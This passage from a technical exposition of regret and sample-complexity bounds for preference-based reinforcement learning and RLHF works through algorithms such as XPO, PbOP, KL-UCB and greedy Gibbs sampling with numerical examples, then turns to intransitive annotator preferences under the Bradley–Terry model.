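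Adding up the sorted widths without squaring them removes the factor ln T and gives a bound of about 2 · √(d · B · T). In the running example, with a million candidates, delta = 0.05, rewards between 0 and 1 and an eluder dimension of d = 10, B is about 3,480. The bound falls below the trivial limit of one per round only after about 140,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the bound on average loss is 0.37 per round.

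### Why the flat part of the curve matters less

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove the factor 1/kappa from the term that grows like √T. They use the fact that neither response can be better than the best one, so the rewards of the chosen pair differ by at most twice the round's average regret. When regret is small, the comparison is nearly even, so the slope of the logistic curve is close to its maximum of 1/4. Lopsided comparisons can happen only in rounds with high regret, and the number of such rounds is limited.

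In the proof, this becomes an inequality of the form

Regret ≤ a + b · √Regret.

Here a is a sum of widths weighted by the local slope, and b² is proportional to the sum of the squared widths. Therefore, Regret ≤ 2a + b². The paper gives a + 2b², which is too small when a is large, but both bounds have the same order. Only b² contains the worst-case slope, and b² grows logarithmically with T.

The ordinary eluder dimension would bring the problem back. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 result that it must grow with the inverse slope for this kind of model. They therefore define independence differently, using the excess log-loss on past queries and the squared reward error times the true local slope on the new one. For d linear features, their regret bound is, up to logarithms,

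2 · d · √T + d³ / kappa.

They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward, which holds for very large T. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, 1/kappa is about 22,000, and with ten features the second term of the regret bound is 22 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that term stays larger than the √T term for about 1.2 trillion rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, it stays larger for only about 65,000 rounds.

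The theorem sets delta to 1/T², which is one in 100 million for 10,000 rounds. For a finite class of a million candidates, this nearly doubles ln(N/delta) compared with delta = 0.05. In simulations with 30 possible responses and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 20 trials, GINOP had lower regret than every competitor except an algorithm for kernel models, which had comparable regret. That algorithm also avoids the inverse slope by working in phases.

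### A random second response

GINOP chooses its pair deterministically given the past labels. Many RLHF algorithms instead draw the second response from the reference policy. They apply optimism to a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the reference policy's average reward. They pick the surviving candidate and response that together give the largest predicted advantage. On the good event, this prediction is at least as high as the best response's true advantage. The chosen response's regret is therefore at most its predicted advantage minus its true advantage, and this difference is at most the width averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy.

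The eluder argument, however, adds up the widths of the pairs that annotators saw. In each round, the difference between the average width and the realized width has mean zero given the past. The sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and the proof needs another concentration inequality to bound it. Widths can be capped at 1 because no round's regret exceeds 1, and Azuma's inequality then gives a separate term of √(8 · T · ln(2/delta)).

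For a million rounds and delta = 0.05, this term is about 5,400, or 1.5% of the main bound of 373,000. It does not depend on the number of candidates or the eluder dimension, so it matters more for a very simple class. Freedman's inequality is sharper because it replaces the number of rounds with a sum of variances. The widths and their variances shrink over time, so the term grows only like √(ln T) and is roughly 2,200 in the example. Either inequality requires its own share of delta.

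### Optimism inside DPO

An explicit search over all surviving reward functions is impractical for a language model. XPO avoids it by adding a term to the DPO loss. In each round, it chooses the policy π that minimizes

α · (sum of ln π(y′) over the reference responses y′ seen so far) − (log-likelihood of the labels under π).

This extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy gives, which may look like a crude way to encourage novelty. The correspondence between policies and rewards shows why it is a form of optimism. If r is the reward that π implies and V is the highest value of the regularized objective under r, then

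(1/eta) · ln π(y′) = (1/eta) · ln π_ref(y′) + r(y′) − V.

A low probability for y′ therefore means that V − r(y′), the policy's implied improvement over y′, is large. The likelihood keeps this implied improvement consistent with the labels.

Xie and colleagues' proof for XPO splits the suboptimality of π exactly into two parts. One is 1/eta times the average of ln π − ln π_best over reference responses, which the bonus keeps small. The other is the error in π's implied reward difference between its own response and a reference response, which is the comparison that annotators label. The proof still has to bound errors on new pairs by errors on past ones, as the eluder argument does, and it uses *coverability* to do so.

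Coverability measures how well a single distribution could cover every policy in the class. For one prompt, it is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in the class gives that response. Suppose the class consists of the reference policy and the two Gibbs policies from the sky example. The highest probabilities are 88.9% for A, 52.5% for B and 30% for C, so the coverability is 1.71. It cannot exceed the number of possible responses. In the example with a million favourite responses, it would be about a million if each policy always gave a different favourite.

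The covering distribution appears only in the analysis, so the algorithm never has to find it or sample from it. Once past policies have given a response enough probability relative to this distribution, no new policy in the class can make the response much more common, so errors on it must already show up in the past data. Before that point, the response can cause only limited loss, and summing these losses over all responses gives the coverability.

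If the reference policy gives the better of two responses once in 10,000 attempts, the offline coverage factor is 10,000, while the coverability is at most 2. Xie and colleagues show that online DPO without a bonus can fail in such a case, because the policy it samples from almost never gives the better response. With constant probability, every policy it produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · exp(eta/8) rounds, or about 134,000 when eta is 100.

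XPO's high-probability guarantee applies to the best policy produced during training, which developers would have to identify with validation data. The bonus weight α depends on δ and on coverability, which is usually unknown. The loss is also non-convex in general, so training may not find the minimum the theorem assumes. Xie and colleagues expect finding it to become harder as the KL penalty gets weaker.

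### When actions have uncertain consequences

XPO's theorem covers responses made up of many steps, as long as each step leads to a predictable next situation. Text generation meets this condition because the next situation is the text so far plus the new token. A robot's next position may depend on chance, in which case an algorithm must learn both what people prefer and what its actions are likely to lead to.

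In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) study this problem with a different type of method from SE-POPO's. In each of K episodes, their algorithm, PbOP, runs two policies for H steps each, and an annotator compares the resulting trajectories. PbOP keeps two confidence sets, one for the preference function and one for the *transitions*, the probabilities of each possible next situation given the current one and the action taken.

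PbOP narrows its set of transition models by predicting the function of the next situation on which the remaining models' predictions differ most. Ordinary reinforcement learning fits transitions by predicting the value of the next situation, but PbOP can't do this because values depend on rewards, which it never observes.

PbOP then keeps every policy that could win at least half its comparisons against every other policy if uncertainty about both preferences and transitions were resolved in its favor. From these policies, it runs the pair with the greatest combined uncertainty. On the good event, the best policy is among those kept, so each chosen policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most a constant times the pair's uncertainty.

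The theorem measures loss in win rate. With probability at least 1 − delta, the regret is at most of order

√(d_trans · H · K · ln(N_trans/delta)) + √(d_pref · K · ln(N_pref/delta)),

up to further logarithms. Each d is an eluder dimension and each N is a covering number. The transition term has a factor of √H because every trajectory provides H observations of the transitions but also H opportunities for error. When both models are linear, a lower bound matches the result except for this √H, which the paper conjectures a finer analysis could remove.

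The trajectories are random, so an Azuma term appears here too, which the proof gives as 4 · √(K · ln(4/delta)). This is too small as stated because the proof bounds a trajectory's transition uncertainty by 1, although that uncertainty is a sum over H steps and could reach H unless the algorithm caps it. The same step also replaces trajectories averaged under the estimated transitions with trajectories run in the real world, without accounting for the difference. Correcting this requires another transition bonus, but regret still grows like √K.

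Because regret is measured in win rates, the theorem's bound does not explicitly divide by the slope of the preference curve. The slope can still affect the bound through d_pref. For a logistic model with d features, the paper bounds the eluder dimension by a term of order d · r², up to a logarithm, where r is the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. For a reward range of 10, r is about 5,500, and the regret bound is multiplied by the same factor.

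PbOP is also impractical to run, since it searches over policies whose actions may depend on the entire history. In 2026, Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, proposed a simpler algorithm based on Q-learning, which estimates the future value of each action. They introduced the *dual episodic eluder dimension*, which takes into account both that labels cover whole trajectories and that labels are comparisons. In problems where rewards and transitions are linear in d features, this dimension is of order d · H, and their regret bound is

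d · H · √T · max(H^(3/2), 1/kappa),

up to logarithms. Here T counts episodes, and kappa is a problem-dependent constant, presumably the smallest slope. The scale of the rewards then decides which term in the maximum is larger. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, 1/kappa is 5.1 and H^(3/2) is larger from three steps on. If each of ten steps can earn up to 1, 1/kappa is 22,000, while H^(3/2) is only 32. The bound is near-optimal in T, but long tasks can still make it enormous.

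### Adding noise instead of a bonus

Planning is much easier when a trajectory's total value is a sum over its steps, because an algorithm can then use dynamic programming to work backwards from the last step. A trajectory's uncertainty is not such a sum. With linear rewards, it is proportional to ‖φ₁ + … + φ_H‖, where φ_h is the feature vector of step h. Two steps with opposite features cancel and contribute no uncertainty, but adding a separate bonus for each would count both in full. An exact bonus would require knowing the whole trajectory before it starts.

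To solve this problem, the algorithm draws one random Gaussian vector ξ at the start of the episode and adds ξ · φ_h to the estimated reward of each step h. These additions sum to ξ · (φ₁ + … + φ_H), and with a suitable covariance for ξ, the spread of the sum matches the uncertainty of the whole trajectory. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) reports that Wu and Sun (2023) used this kind of randomization in the first computationally efficient preference-based algorithm for linear problems with unknown transitions. Wu and Sun's regret bound holds for each fixed problem, without averaging over a prior.

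Unlike a bonus, noise makes the estimate optimistic only some of the time. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation with probability 16%. If one standard deviation is enough to cover the estimation error, the estimated value of the best policy is optimistic in at least 16% of episodes. The proof has to use these episodes to limit the regret in the others, which increases the bound by a constant factor.

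Pavlovic and colleagues extend this approach to kernel models, in which rewards and transitions can be any sufficiently smooth functions rather than linear combinations of a few features. Their algorithm, PROSTO, draws separate noise for the two policies and plans each one greedily. The logarithm of the covering number grows like a power of 1/ε for smooth functions, compared with ln(1/ε) for linear models. PROSTO therefore has to balance ε against the size of the confidence sets, and its regret grows faster than in linear models.

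With probability at least 1 − delta, for any delta up to about 0.04, regret after K episodes grows no faster than K raised to the power

1 − (b − 1)² / (2 · b · (b + 1)), with b = 1 + 2 · ν/D.

Here ν is the smoothness of the functions, which the table sets to 2.5, and D is the number of input dimensions. The table also includes the one-step problem for comparison. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* proves regret of order √(Γ(T) · T) for that problem, where Γ(T) is the maximum information gain, a measure of the kernel's complexity that grows roughly like T^(1/b) for these functions.

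| Input dimensions | Exponent, one step | Exponent, PROSTO | Extra episodes needed to halve PROSTO's average regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 10 times as many |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 4,096 times as many |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 | about a billion times as many |

PROSTO's average regret goes to zero for all of these functions, and its running time is polynomial in K. But with ten input dimensions, the guaranteed rate of improvement is too slow to be useful. The bound also contains the largest inverse slope, which can be exponential in the number of steps. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their rate is the best possible. The partitioning methods that achieve the best rates with a numerical reward at every step require knowing which region of the input space a trajectory will visit, and a label on the whole trajectory does not identify which region caused the result.

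### Sampling from a posterior

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is another form of randomization. It requires a *prior*, which gives each candidate reward an initial probability. The algorithm uses the labels to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. In each round, it draws a candidate from the updated distribution and acts as if that candidate were the true reward.

The proof needs no optimistic choice. Suppose nature draws the true reward from the prior. Given the labels so far, the algorithm's sampled reward and the true reward then have the same distribution, and so do their best responses. Let U(x) be the highest plausible advantage of response x over a fixed baseline. Since U depends only on past data, its average is the same for the response the algorithm picks and for the truly best response. On the good event, U is at least the true advantage of the best response,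 so

average regret ≤ average of [U(x) − true advantage of x], for the chosen response x.

The right-hand side is again a width, so the eluder argument applies. For multi-step problems with numerical rewards, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) uses this approach to prove a regret bound of order √(d_K · d_E · T), where d_E is an eluder dimension and d_K measures the size of the class.

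*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Dueling Posterior Sampling, which Novoseller and colleagues introduced in 2020, as the first algorithm for trajectory preferences with solid regret guarantees. These guarantees are Bayesian, and Chen and colleagues describe them as asymptotic, so they do not bound regret after any particular number of rounds. Wu and Sun also propose a posterior-sampling algorithm for nonlinear models and bound its regret averaged over the prior.

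Such an average can be low even when regret is high for particular rewards. Suppose average regret over 10,000 rounds is 100. The algorithm could have the maximum regret of 10,000 on rewards with a total prior probability of 1% and zero regret on all the others. If people's true preferences were in that 1%, every run would have regret of 10,000. The guarantees for XPO and PbOP instead hold for each fixed reward or preference function that meets their assumptions, with probability at least 1 − delta over the randomness of the run.

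## Why does KL regularization make regret grow more slowly?

The √T bounds in the previous section ignore the KL penalty. If the penalty is part of the objective, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. The penalty reduces the regret caused by estimation errors without making the labels more informative. With the penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards adds regret proportional to its square, whereas without it the added regret can be as large as the error itself.

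### A loss proportional to the squared error

Take a single prompt. Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward and substituting the result into J makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

J(best) − J(π) = (1/eta) · KL(π, π_best).

Because this holds for every policy π, regularized regret measures a policy's distance from the optimal policy. A policy has zero regret only if it gives every response, including bad ones, the same probability as the optimal policy does.

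Now let π be the Gibbs policy of an estimated reward, and let g be the estimated reward minus the true one. The rewards R + s · g lead from the truth at s = 0 to the estimate at s = 1, and each has its own Gibbs policy. If Var_s(g) is the variance of g over responses drawn from the policy at s, differentiating the divergence and integrating along the path gives

J(best) − J(π) = eta · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(g) ds ≤ (eta/2) · (largest Var_s(g)).

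A variance is never larger than the average square, so the loss is at most eta/2 times an average squared error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved this kind of bound with eta in place of eta/2. (The equality printed in their lemma omits a factor between 0 and 1, but the upper bound is correct.)

The variance also suits comparisons. Adding the same constant to every estimated reward doesn't change it, and comparisons cannot reveal that constant anyway.

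In the "Why is the sky blue?" example with eta = 1, suppose the estimates for B and C are exact and A's is too low. Both losses in the table are relative to the optimal Gibbs policy.

| Estimated reward of A (true value 0.9) | Loss in J | Loss in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0038 | 0.0168 |
| 0.80 | 0.0010 | 0.0086 |
| 0.85 | 0.00025 | 0.0044 |

Halving the error divides the loss in J by about four, because J is flat near its maximum. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives A. If the estimate puts A just below B, the learned policy switches to B and loses 0.3, as much as the error that caused the switch.

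### From squared errors to a logarithm

Suppose the error in round t is 1/√t, as it would be if every round gave one more useful observation. Over 10,000 rounds, the errors add up to about 198 and their squares to about 9.8. Over T rounds, the sum of the errors grows like √T and the sum of their squares like ln T.

A real algorithm doesn't observe every response equally often, so the proof again needs the eluder dimension d to link errors on new queries to errors on old ones. The squared errors then sum to about d · ln(NT/delta), and regret is of order

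eta · d · ln(NT/delta).

Papers on the regularized problem usually define d by adding up the sizes of the surprises instead of counting them, so d can itself contain a factor of ln T.

Earlier proofs for the same objective gave regret bounds of order √T. According to the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues that introduced the KL-UCB algorithm, those proofs used the fact that the chosen policy maximizes the estimated objective only to show that one term is at most zero. That term equals −(1/eta) · KL(π_best, π) and cancels most of the others. Replacing it with zero leaves a sum of errors instead of a sum of squared errors.

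### The speed-up does not extend to reward

The last column of the table falls only in proportion to the error. With A's reward estimated at 0.7, the policy loses 0.0168 in expected reward, but it stays closer to the reference policy, and the smaller KL penalty offsets most of that loss. A logarithmic bound on regularized regret therefore doesn't give a logarithmic bound on lost reward, even relative to the optimal Gibbs policy.

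The difference is much larger relative to the best response. The optimal policy for eta = 1 has zero regularized regret, but as the first section showed, it loses 0.31 per prompt against a policy that always answers A. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* likewise remarks that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may be far from optimal in ordinary regret.

A larger eta reduces this loss. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability p, then

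lost reward per round ≤ suboptimality in J + ln(1/p)/eta.

If the regularized regret is eta · L, the total reward lost over T rounds is at most eta · L + T · ln(1/p)/eta. The best choice of eta makes this bound 2 · √(T · L · ln(1/p)), which is again of order √T, so the penalty does not improve the usual rate for anyone who cares only about reward. For T = 10,000, L = 100 and p = 20%, the best eta is about 13 and the bound is about 2,500.

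When eta is very small, there is also little to gain from learning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that the reference policy is at most eta/8 below the optimum. At eta = 0.1, an algorithm that ignored every label and always played the reference policy would have regret of at most 0.0125 per round.

### Two batches of comparisons

The squared error in the formula is an average over Gibbs policies that lie between the optimal policy and the learned one. A proof must connect these policies to the ones that generated the data, which are different. The main results differ mostly in how they do this.

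In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues use two batches of labels. The algorithm collects m comparisons with the reference policy, fits a reward, and builds the Gibbs policy of that estimate. It then collects n more comparisons with this intermediate policy and refits the reward to all the data. For a final suboptimality of order ε with probability at least 1 − 6 · delta, the theorem requires

- m of order eta² · D² · exp(B) · ln(N/delta),
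- n of order (eta/ε) · exp(B) · ln(N/delta).

B is the largest possible reward, and exp(B) comes from the flat part of the logistic curve. D² measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of two candidates' squared disagreement on one response to their average squared disagreement under the reference policy, after removing any constant shift for each prompt.

The first batch only has to estimate every response's reward to within 1/eta. If two reward functions differ by at most c on every response, their Gibbs policies' probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp(2 · eta · c). The intermediate and final estimates are each within 1/eta of the true reward, so they differ by at most 2/eta, and the factor is at most e⁴, about 55. The second batch therefore covers every policy in the formula up to a constant factor, and a squared error of order 1/n gives a loss of order eta/n.

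Coverage thus affects the size of the first batch but not the number of labels needed for higher accuracy. For example, if eta = 10 and D² = 100, the first batch needs 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and shared factors. The second needs 1,000 for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 for ε = 0.001. At the usual rate of 1/ε², reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 would multiply the number of labels by 100 instead of 10.

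The two-batch plan is also convenient because annotators don't have to wait for a new model after every label. But it is practical only when D² is moderate. If two candidates differ only on a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 attempts, D² is in the thousands, and at eta = 10 the first batch needs hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For eta above 4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least an order of

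min(eta/ε, 1/ε²) · ln(N)

comparisons on some problem, where N is the covering number of the reward class. The first term is smaller only if ε is below 1/eta. At eta = 1,000, an algorithm aiming for an error of 0.002 therefore gets no help from the penalty in this bound.

### Optimism shifts the error to observed responses

KL-UCB needs no coverage assumption. In each round, it fits a reward to the ratings so far, adds an uncertainty bonus to the fitted reward of every response, and plays the Gibbs policy of the sum. On the good event, this optimistic reward is at least as high as the true one everywhere, so g is never negative.

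As s moves from 0 to 1, the policies on the path shift probability towards responses with larger g. If g is never negative, those are also the responses with larger g², so the average of g² rises along the path. It is highest at s = 1, under the policy that the algorithm plays. Hence

loss in a round ≤ (eta/2) · (average of g² under the played policy).

Any response that contributes much to this average also has a good chance of appearing in the data, where its rating reduces the uncertainty. This can fail without optimism. Suppose eta = 10 and the reward estimates are correct except that A's reward is estimated at 0.1. The learned policy then gives A about once in 370 attempts, while the optimal policy gives it 88.9% of the time. The error matters a great deal under the optimal policy, but the learned policy rarely collects the data that would correct it.

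Since g is at most twice the bonus, the total loss is at most a constant times eta times the sum of squared bonuses. Zhao and colleagues obtain the bound above, of order eta · d · ln(NT/delta), with probability at least 1 − delta. Their theorem sets the bonus multiplier to 16 · ln(NT/delta), but the stated bound requires the square of the multiplier to equal this value, as it does in their later theorem for tasks with several steps.

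That theorem covers tasks with H steps, and its bound is of order eta · H² · d · ln(NTH/delta), where N now also counts the possible bonus functions and d is the sum of the steps' eluder dimensions. The proof replaces the optimal policy with the learned one a single step at a time. Consecutive policies differ at only one step, so the one-step argument applies to each pair. An error at a late step also distorts the estimated values of earlier steps, which contributes to the factor H².

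Both theorems assume numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues say that the results extend readily to comparisons, without giving a proof. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, Wang and colleagues supply one in their 2026 paper. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order

min(eta · d, √(d · T)),

up to logarithms.

### Sampling without a bonus

Wu and colleagues leave out the uncertainty bonus, which is hard to compute for every possible response from a language model. Their greedy algorithm plays the Gibbs policy of the maximum likelihood estimate.

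In an ordinary bandit problem, one unlucky label can make the best response look bad, and a greedy algorithm may then never try it again. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(eta) of the reference policy's, so it cannot drop a response altogether. If the reference policy gives response A 20% of the time, a Gibbs policy with eta = 1 gives it at least 7.4% of the time, whatever the estimated rewards. With eta = 10, that minimum falls to about one in 110,000.

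Any two Gibbs policies therefore differ by a factor of at most exp(2 · eta). The average squared error under the policies in the formula is at most exp(2 · eta) times the average under the policy the algorithm plays, which the eluder argument bounds. Wu and colleagues state their regret bound as exp(eta) · d · ln(NT/delta). Wang and colleagues traced the dependence on eta through the proof and found eta · exp(2 · eta) in place of exp(eta).

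In simulations with six possible responses, five features and eta = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than an optimistic algorithm, but that regret grew at a very similar rate for both. Greedy sampling is easier to get right when eta is this small.

### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues noticed that the same fact makes the eluder dimension unnecessary. The factor exp(2 · eta) applies to every policy the algorithm has ever played, so the proof can compare the next policy with the average of all earlier ones:

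1. By the likelihood bound, the expected squared errors of the current estimate under all t − 1 earlier policies sum to at most a constant times ln(NT/delta).
2. Their average is therefore at most a constant times ln(NT/delta)/(t − 1).
3. The average squared error under any Gibbs policy is at most exp(2 · eta) times larger.
4. Multiplying by eta and adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives regret of order eta · exp(2 · eta) · ln T · ln(NT/delta).

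KL regularization can keep regret small even when the algorithm doesn't find the favourite response. In the earlier example with a million candidates, each with a different favourite, finding the favourite takes on the order of a million attempts. Suppose the reference policy gives each of a million responses with equal probability. At eta = 1, the optimal policy gives the favourite with a probability of only 2.7 in a million, and the reference policy's value under the regularized objective is less than one millionth below the optimum. The greedy algorithm still doesn't find the favourite, but finding it would barely improve the objective.

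At eta = 20, the optimal policy gives the favourite 99.8% of the time and has J = 0.31, while J for the reference policy is almost zero. Finding the favourite now matters, and the bound allows for the search because exp(2 · eta) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

### When does greedy sampling have the better bound?

The greedy bound and the optimistic bound share the factor eta · ln(NT/delta). What remains is exp(2 · eta) · ln T for greedy sampling and d for optimism. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when

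eta < ½ · ln(d / ln T).

| Eluder dimension d | Greedy bound better below, T = 10,000 | Greedy bound better below, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | eta = 0.04 | never |
| 100 | eta = 1.2 | eta = 1.0 |
| 1,000 | eta = 2.3 | eta = 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | eta = 5.8 | eta = 5.6 |

Even a huge eluder dimension raises the threshold only to about 6. The penalties reported for InstructGPT correspond to eta between 50 and 100. If its rewards had a range of 1, the greedy bound at eta = 50 would be smaller only for d above 10⁴⁴, where both bounds would be useless.

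Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. Over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds, greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate eta, while KL-UCB had lower regret for large eta. These results support the direction of the trade-off but provide little evidence about the thresholds in the table, because the formulas leave out constants.

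Some exponential dependence on eta does occur when sampling without a bonus. In the example from Xie and colleagues in the previous section, online DPO stayed well below the optimum for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with eta. But the exponent 2 · eta is for the worst possible pair of Gibbs policies. In the example above where the estimate of A was 0.1 and eta was 10, the optimal policy gave A about 330 times as often as the learned one, whereas exp(2 · eta) is 485 million.

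### How low can regret go?

For a single prompt with K possible responses and numerical ratings, upper and lower bounds nearly meet. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses a version of KL-UCB that estimates each response's reward separately. With probability at least 1 − 3 · delta, and ignoring logarithms of K and 1/delta, its regret is of order

- eta · K · ln²T if eta is at most √(T/K),
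- √(K · T · ln T) if eta is larger.

The general theorem for KL-UCB would give a regret bound of eta · K² · ln²T here, because both d and ln N grow in proportion to K. Treating each response separately reduces this bound by a factor of K.

No algorithm can do much better. For eta up to √(T/K), every algorithm has regret of at least order eta · K · ln(T/(eta² · K)) on some problem. For larger eta, the lower bound is of order √(K · T), up to a factor of ln K near the boundary.

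The table shows the sizes for K = 100 and a million rounds, where √(T/K) is 100. It leaves out constants and the remaining logarithms, so its entries are orders of growth, not predictions. It uses the smaller of the two upper bounds, because the second bound holds for every eta and its proof doesn't need the penalty.

| eta | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 920 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 37,000 |
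| 1,000 | 10,000 | 37,000 |

The boundary is at √(T/K) because that is the value of eta at which errors in the estimated rewards are about 1/eta. After T rounds spread over K responses, the error in each reward is about √(K/T). A Gibbs policy treats two responses similarly if their rewards differ by much less than 1/eta. Errors smaller than 1/eta therefore change the policy only slightly, and the regret they add is quadratic in their size. When the errors are larger, the policy changes almost as abruptly as one that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

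For a fixed eta, the slow growth therefore starts only after about eta² · K rounds, which is 250,000 rounds when eta = 50 and K = 100. The paper's simulations, with four responses and a million rounds, are consistent with this. On logarithmic axes, the regret curve without a penalty has a slope of one half, while the curves with a penalty flatten over time, and flatten more when eta is smaller.

The lower bound for strong regularization needs a new construction. The usual proof takes two problems that differ in the reward of one response, but a heavy penalty makes every good policy give that response only about 1/K of the time, so confusing the two problems costs little. The paper instead lets half of the responses have rewards slightly above or below ½, by about √(K/t). After t rounds, an algorithm cannot reliably tell which of them are above. Each mistake costs about eta/t, there are on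 the order of K mistakes, and adding up eta · K/t over the rounds gives the logarithm. (Since the rewards cannot change from round to round, the final proof draws them from a continuous range that works for all t at once.)

As in the previous section, the proof of the upper bound must account for the difference between the responses that the policy could have given and those it gave. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would add a √T term that cancels the whole benefit of the penalty, so the proof uses Freedman's inequality instead. Freedman's inequality depends on the total variance, which is random, so the proof applies the inequality separately for variance limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T, and adds up the failure probabilities. For a million rounds, this takes about 20 limits and adds only about 3 to the logarithm in the bound.

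The two bounds still differ by a factor of ln T. The paper conjectures that this factor comes mainly from the high-probability guarantee, which requires accurate estimates in all T rounds at once.

### Faster rates from fixed datasets

The squared-error formula also applies to offline learning, where it changes the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. For greedy learning from n Bradley–Terry comparisons, Wu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − delta, if

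n ≥ 6 · eta · exp(2 · eta + 1) · C_ref · ln(N/delta) / ε.

C_ref measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference policy, and is 1 if the data match that policy exactly. For eta = 1, a million candidates, delta = 0.05 and C_ref = 1, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 203,000 comparisons, and reaching ε = 0.001 takes ten times as many.

The exponent can be halved if both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy. The variance of g under any Gibbs policy is at most exp(eta) times its variance under the reference policy. Combining this with the likelihood bound from the second section gives

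suboptimality ≤ 13 · eta · exp(eta) · ln(N/delta) / n.

About 59,000 comparisons are then enough in the same example, but at eta = 10 and the same accuracy, it still takes nearly 5 billion.

Pessimism removes the exponential factor by reversing the argument for optimism. If the estimated reward is never above the true one, g is never positive, and the average of g² is highest at s = 0, under the optimal policy. The data then only need to cover that policy. In the sky example with eta = 10, the optimal policy gives A 4.4 times as often as the reference policy, so the coverage factor is 4.4 instead of exp(eta) = 22,000.

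Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out the exact rates for S prompts with A possible responses each. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each average rating and returns the Gibbs policy of the result. If C is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, then with probability at least 1 − delta, and up to logarithms, the suboptimality is of order

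- eta · S · A · C / n if eta is at most about √(n/(S · A · C)),
- √(S · A · C / n) if eta is larger.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, C is 5, and the dataset has a million ratings. The boundary is then at eta = 4.5. The formula gives 0.10 at eta = 2 and 0.22 above the boundary. At eta = 50, the fast rate would require about 125 million ratings.

Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order, up to logarithms, for expected suboptimality. The factor A is surprising for large eta because the rate for ordinary offline bandits, √(S · C/n), doesn't include it. The factor comes from ties between responses. Suppose three of nine responses are equally good and the reference policy chooses uniformly among all nine. A policy that always chooses the same good response has C = 9. The optimal KL-regularized policy spreads its probability over all three good responses,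 even as eta goes to infinity, so its C is only about 3. The learning problem is as hard as before, but the coverage factor is smaller, so A accounts for the remaining difficulty.

These rates are for ratings. As Wu and colleagues note, earlier work with pessimism reaches the 1/n rate for Bradley–Terry comparisons as well.

### How new data improve coverage

With a fixed dataset, C multiplies the entire bound, so when coverage is poor, every further gain in accuracy requires more data. If the algorithm can collect new responses from its own policy, coverage can improve as it learns. If every estimated reward is within c of the truth, the optimal policy's probability for any response is at most exp(2 · eta · c) times the learned policy's.

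| Largest reward error c | Largest coverage factor at eta = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 |

A better estimate gives a policy that covers the optimum better, so the next batch of responses from that policy improves the estimate more. The two-batch method of Zhao and colleagues uses this effect once. Further updates can reduce the coverage factor from the guaranteed 55 towards 1, but they cannot improve the 1/n rate.

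The KL penalty is essential because without it, a learned policy tends to settle on one response and stop producing data about the others. The optimal Gibbs policy can still produce every response that the reference policy can, so a policy close to it keeps testing the alternatives about as often as is optimal under the objective.

The first batch still has to be large enough to keep the error small. At eta = 10, an error of 0.5 allows the learned policy's coverage factor to be as large as exp(eta), which is also the worst case for the reference policy, so switching to the learned policy might not help. It can even hurt. In Li and Yan's example, an algorithm that draws both responses from its current policy keeps comparing two bad responses.

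## What if the preferences come from no single reward?

The fast rates in the previous section assume that every response has a hidden reward. But groups of people can have preferences that no reward reproduces, even when each person is consistent.

### A cycle among three answers

Suppose there are three good answers to "Why is the sky blue?": A is brief, B is detailed, and C uses an analogy. A third of the annotators rank them A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two of the three groups place A above B, so a random annotator prefers A to B with probability 2/3. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3.

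Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, maximum likelihood tends towards equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. More data will not remove this error of 17 percentage points. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits the data perfectly but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

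The model can also fail without a cycle, because it lets any two of the three probabilities determine the third. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the model A must beat C 84% of the time.

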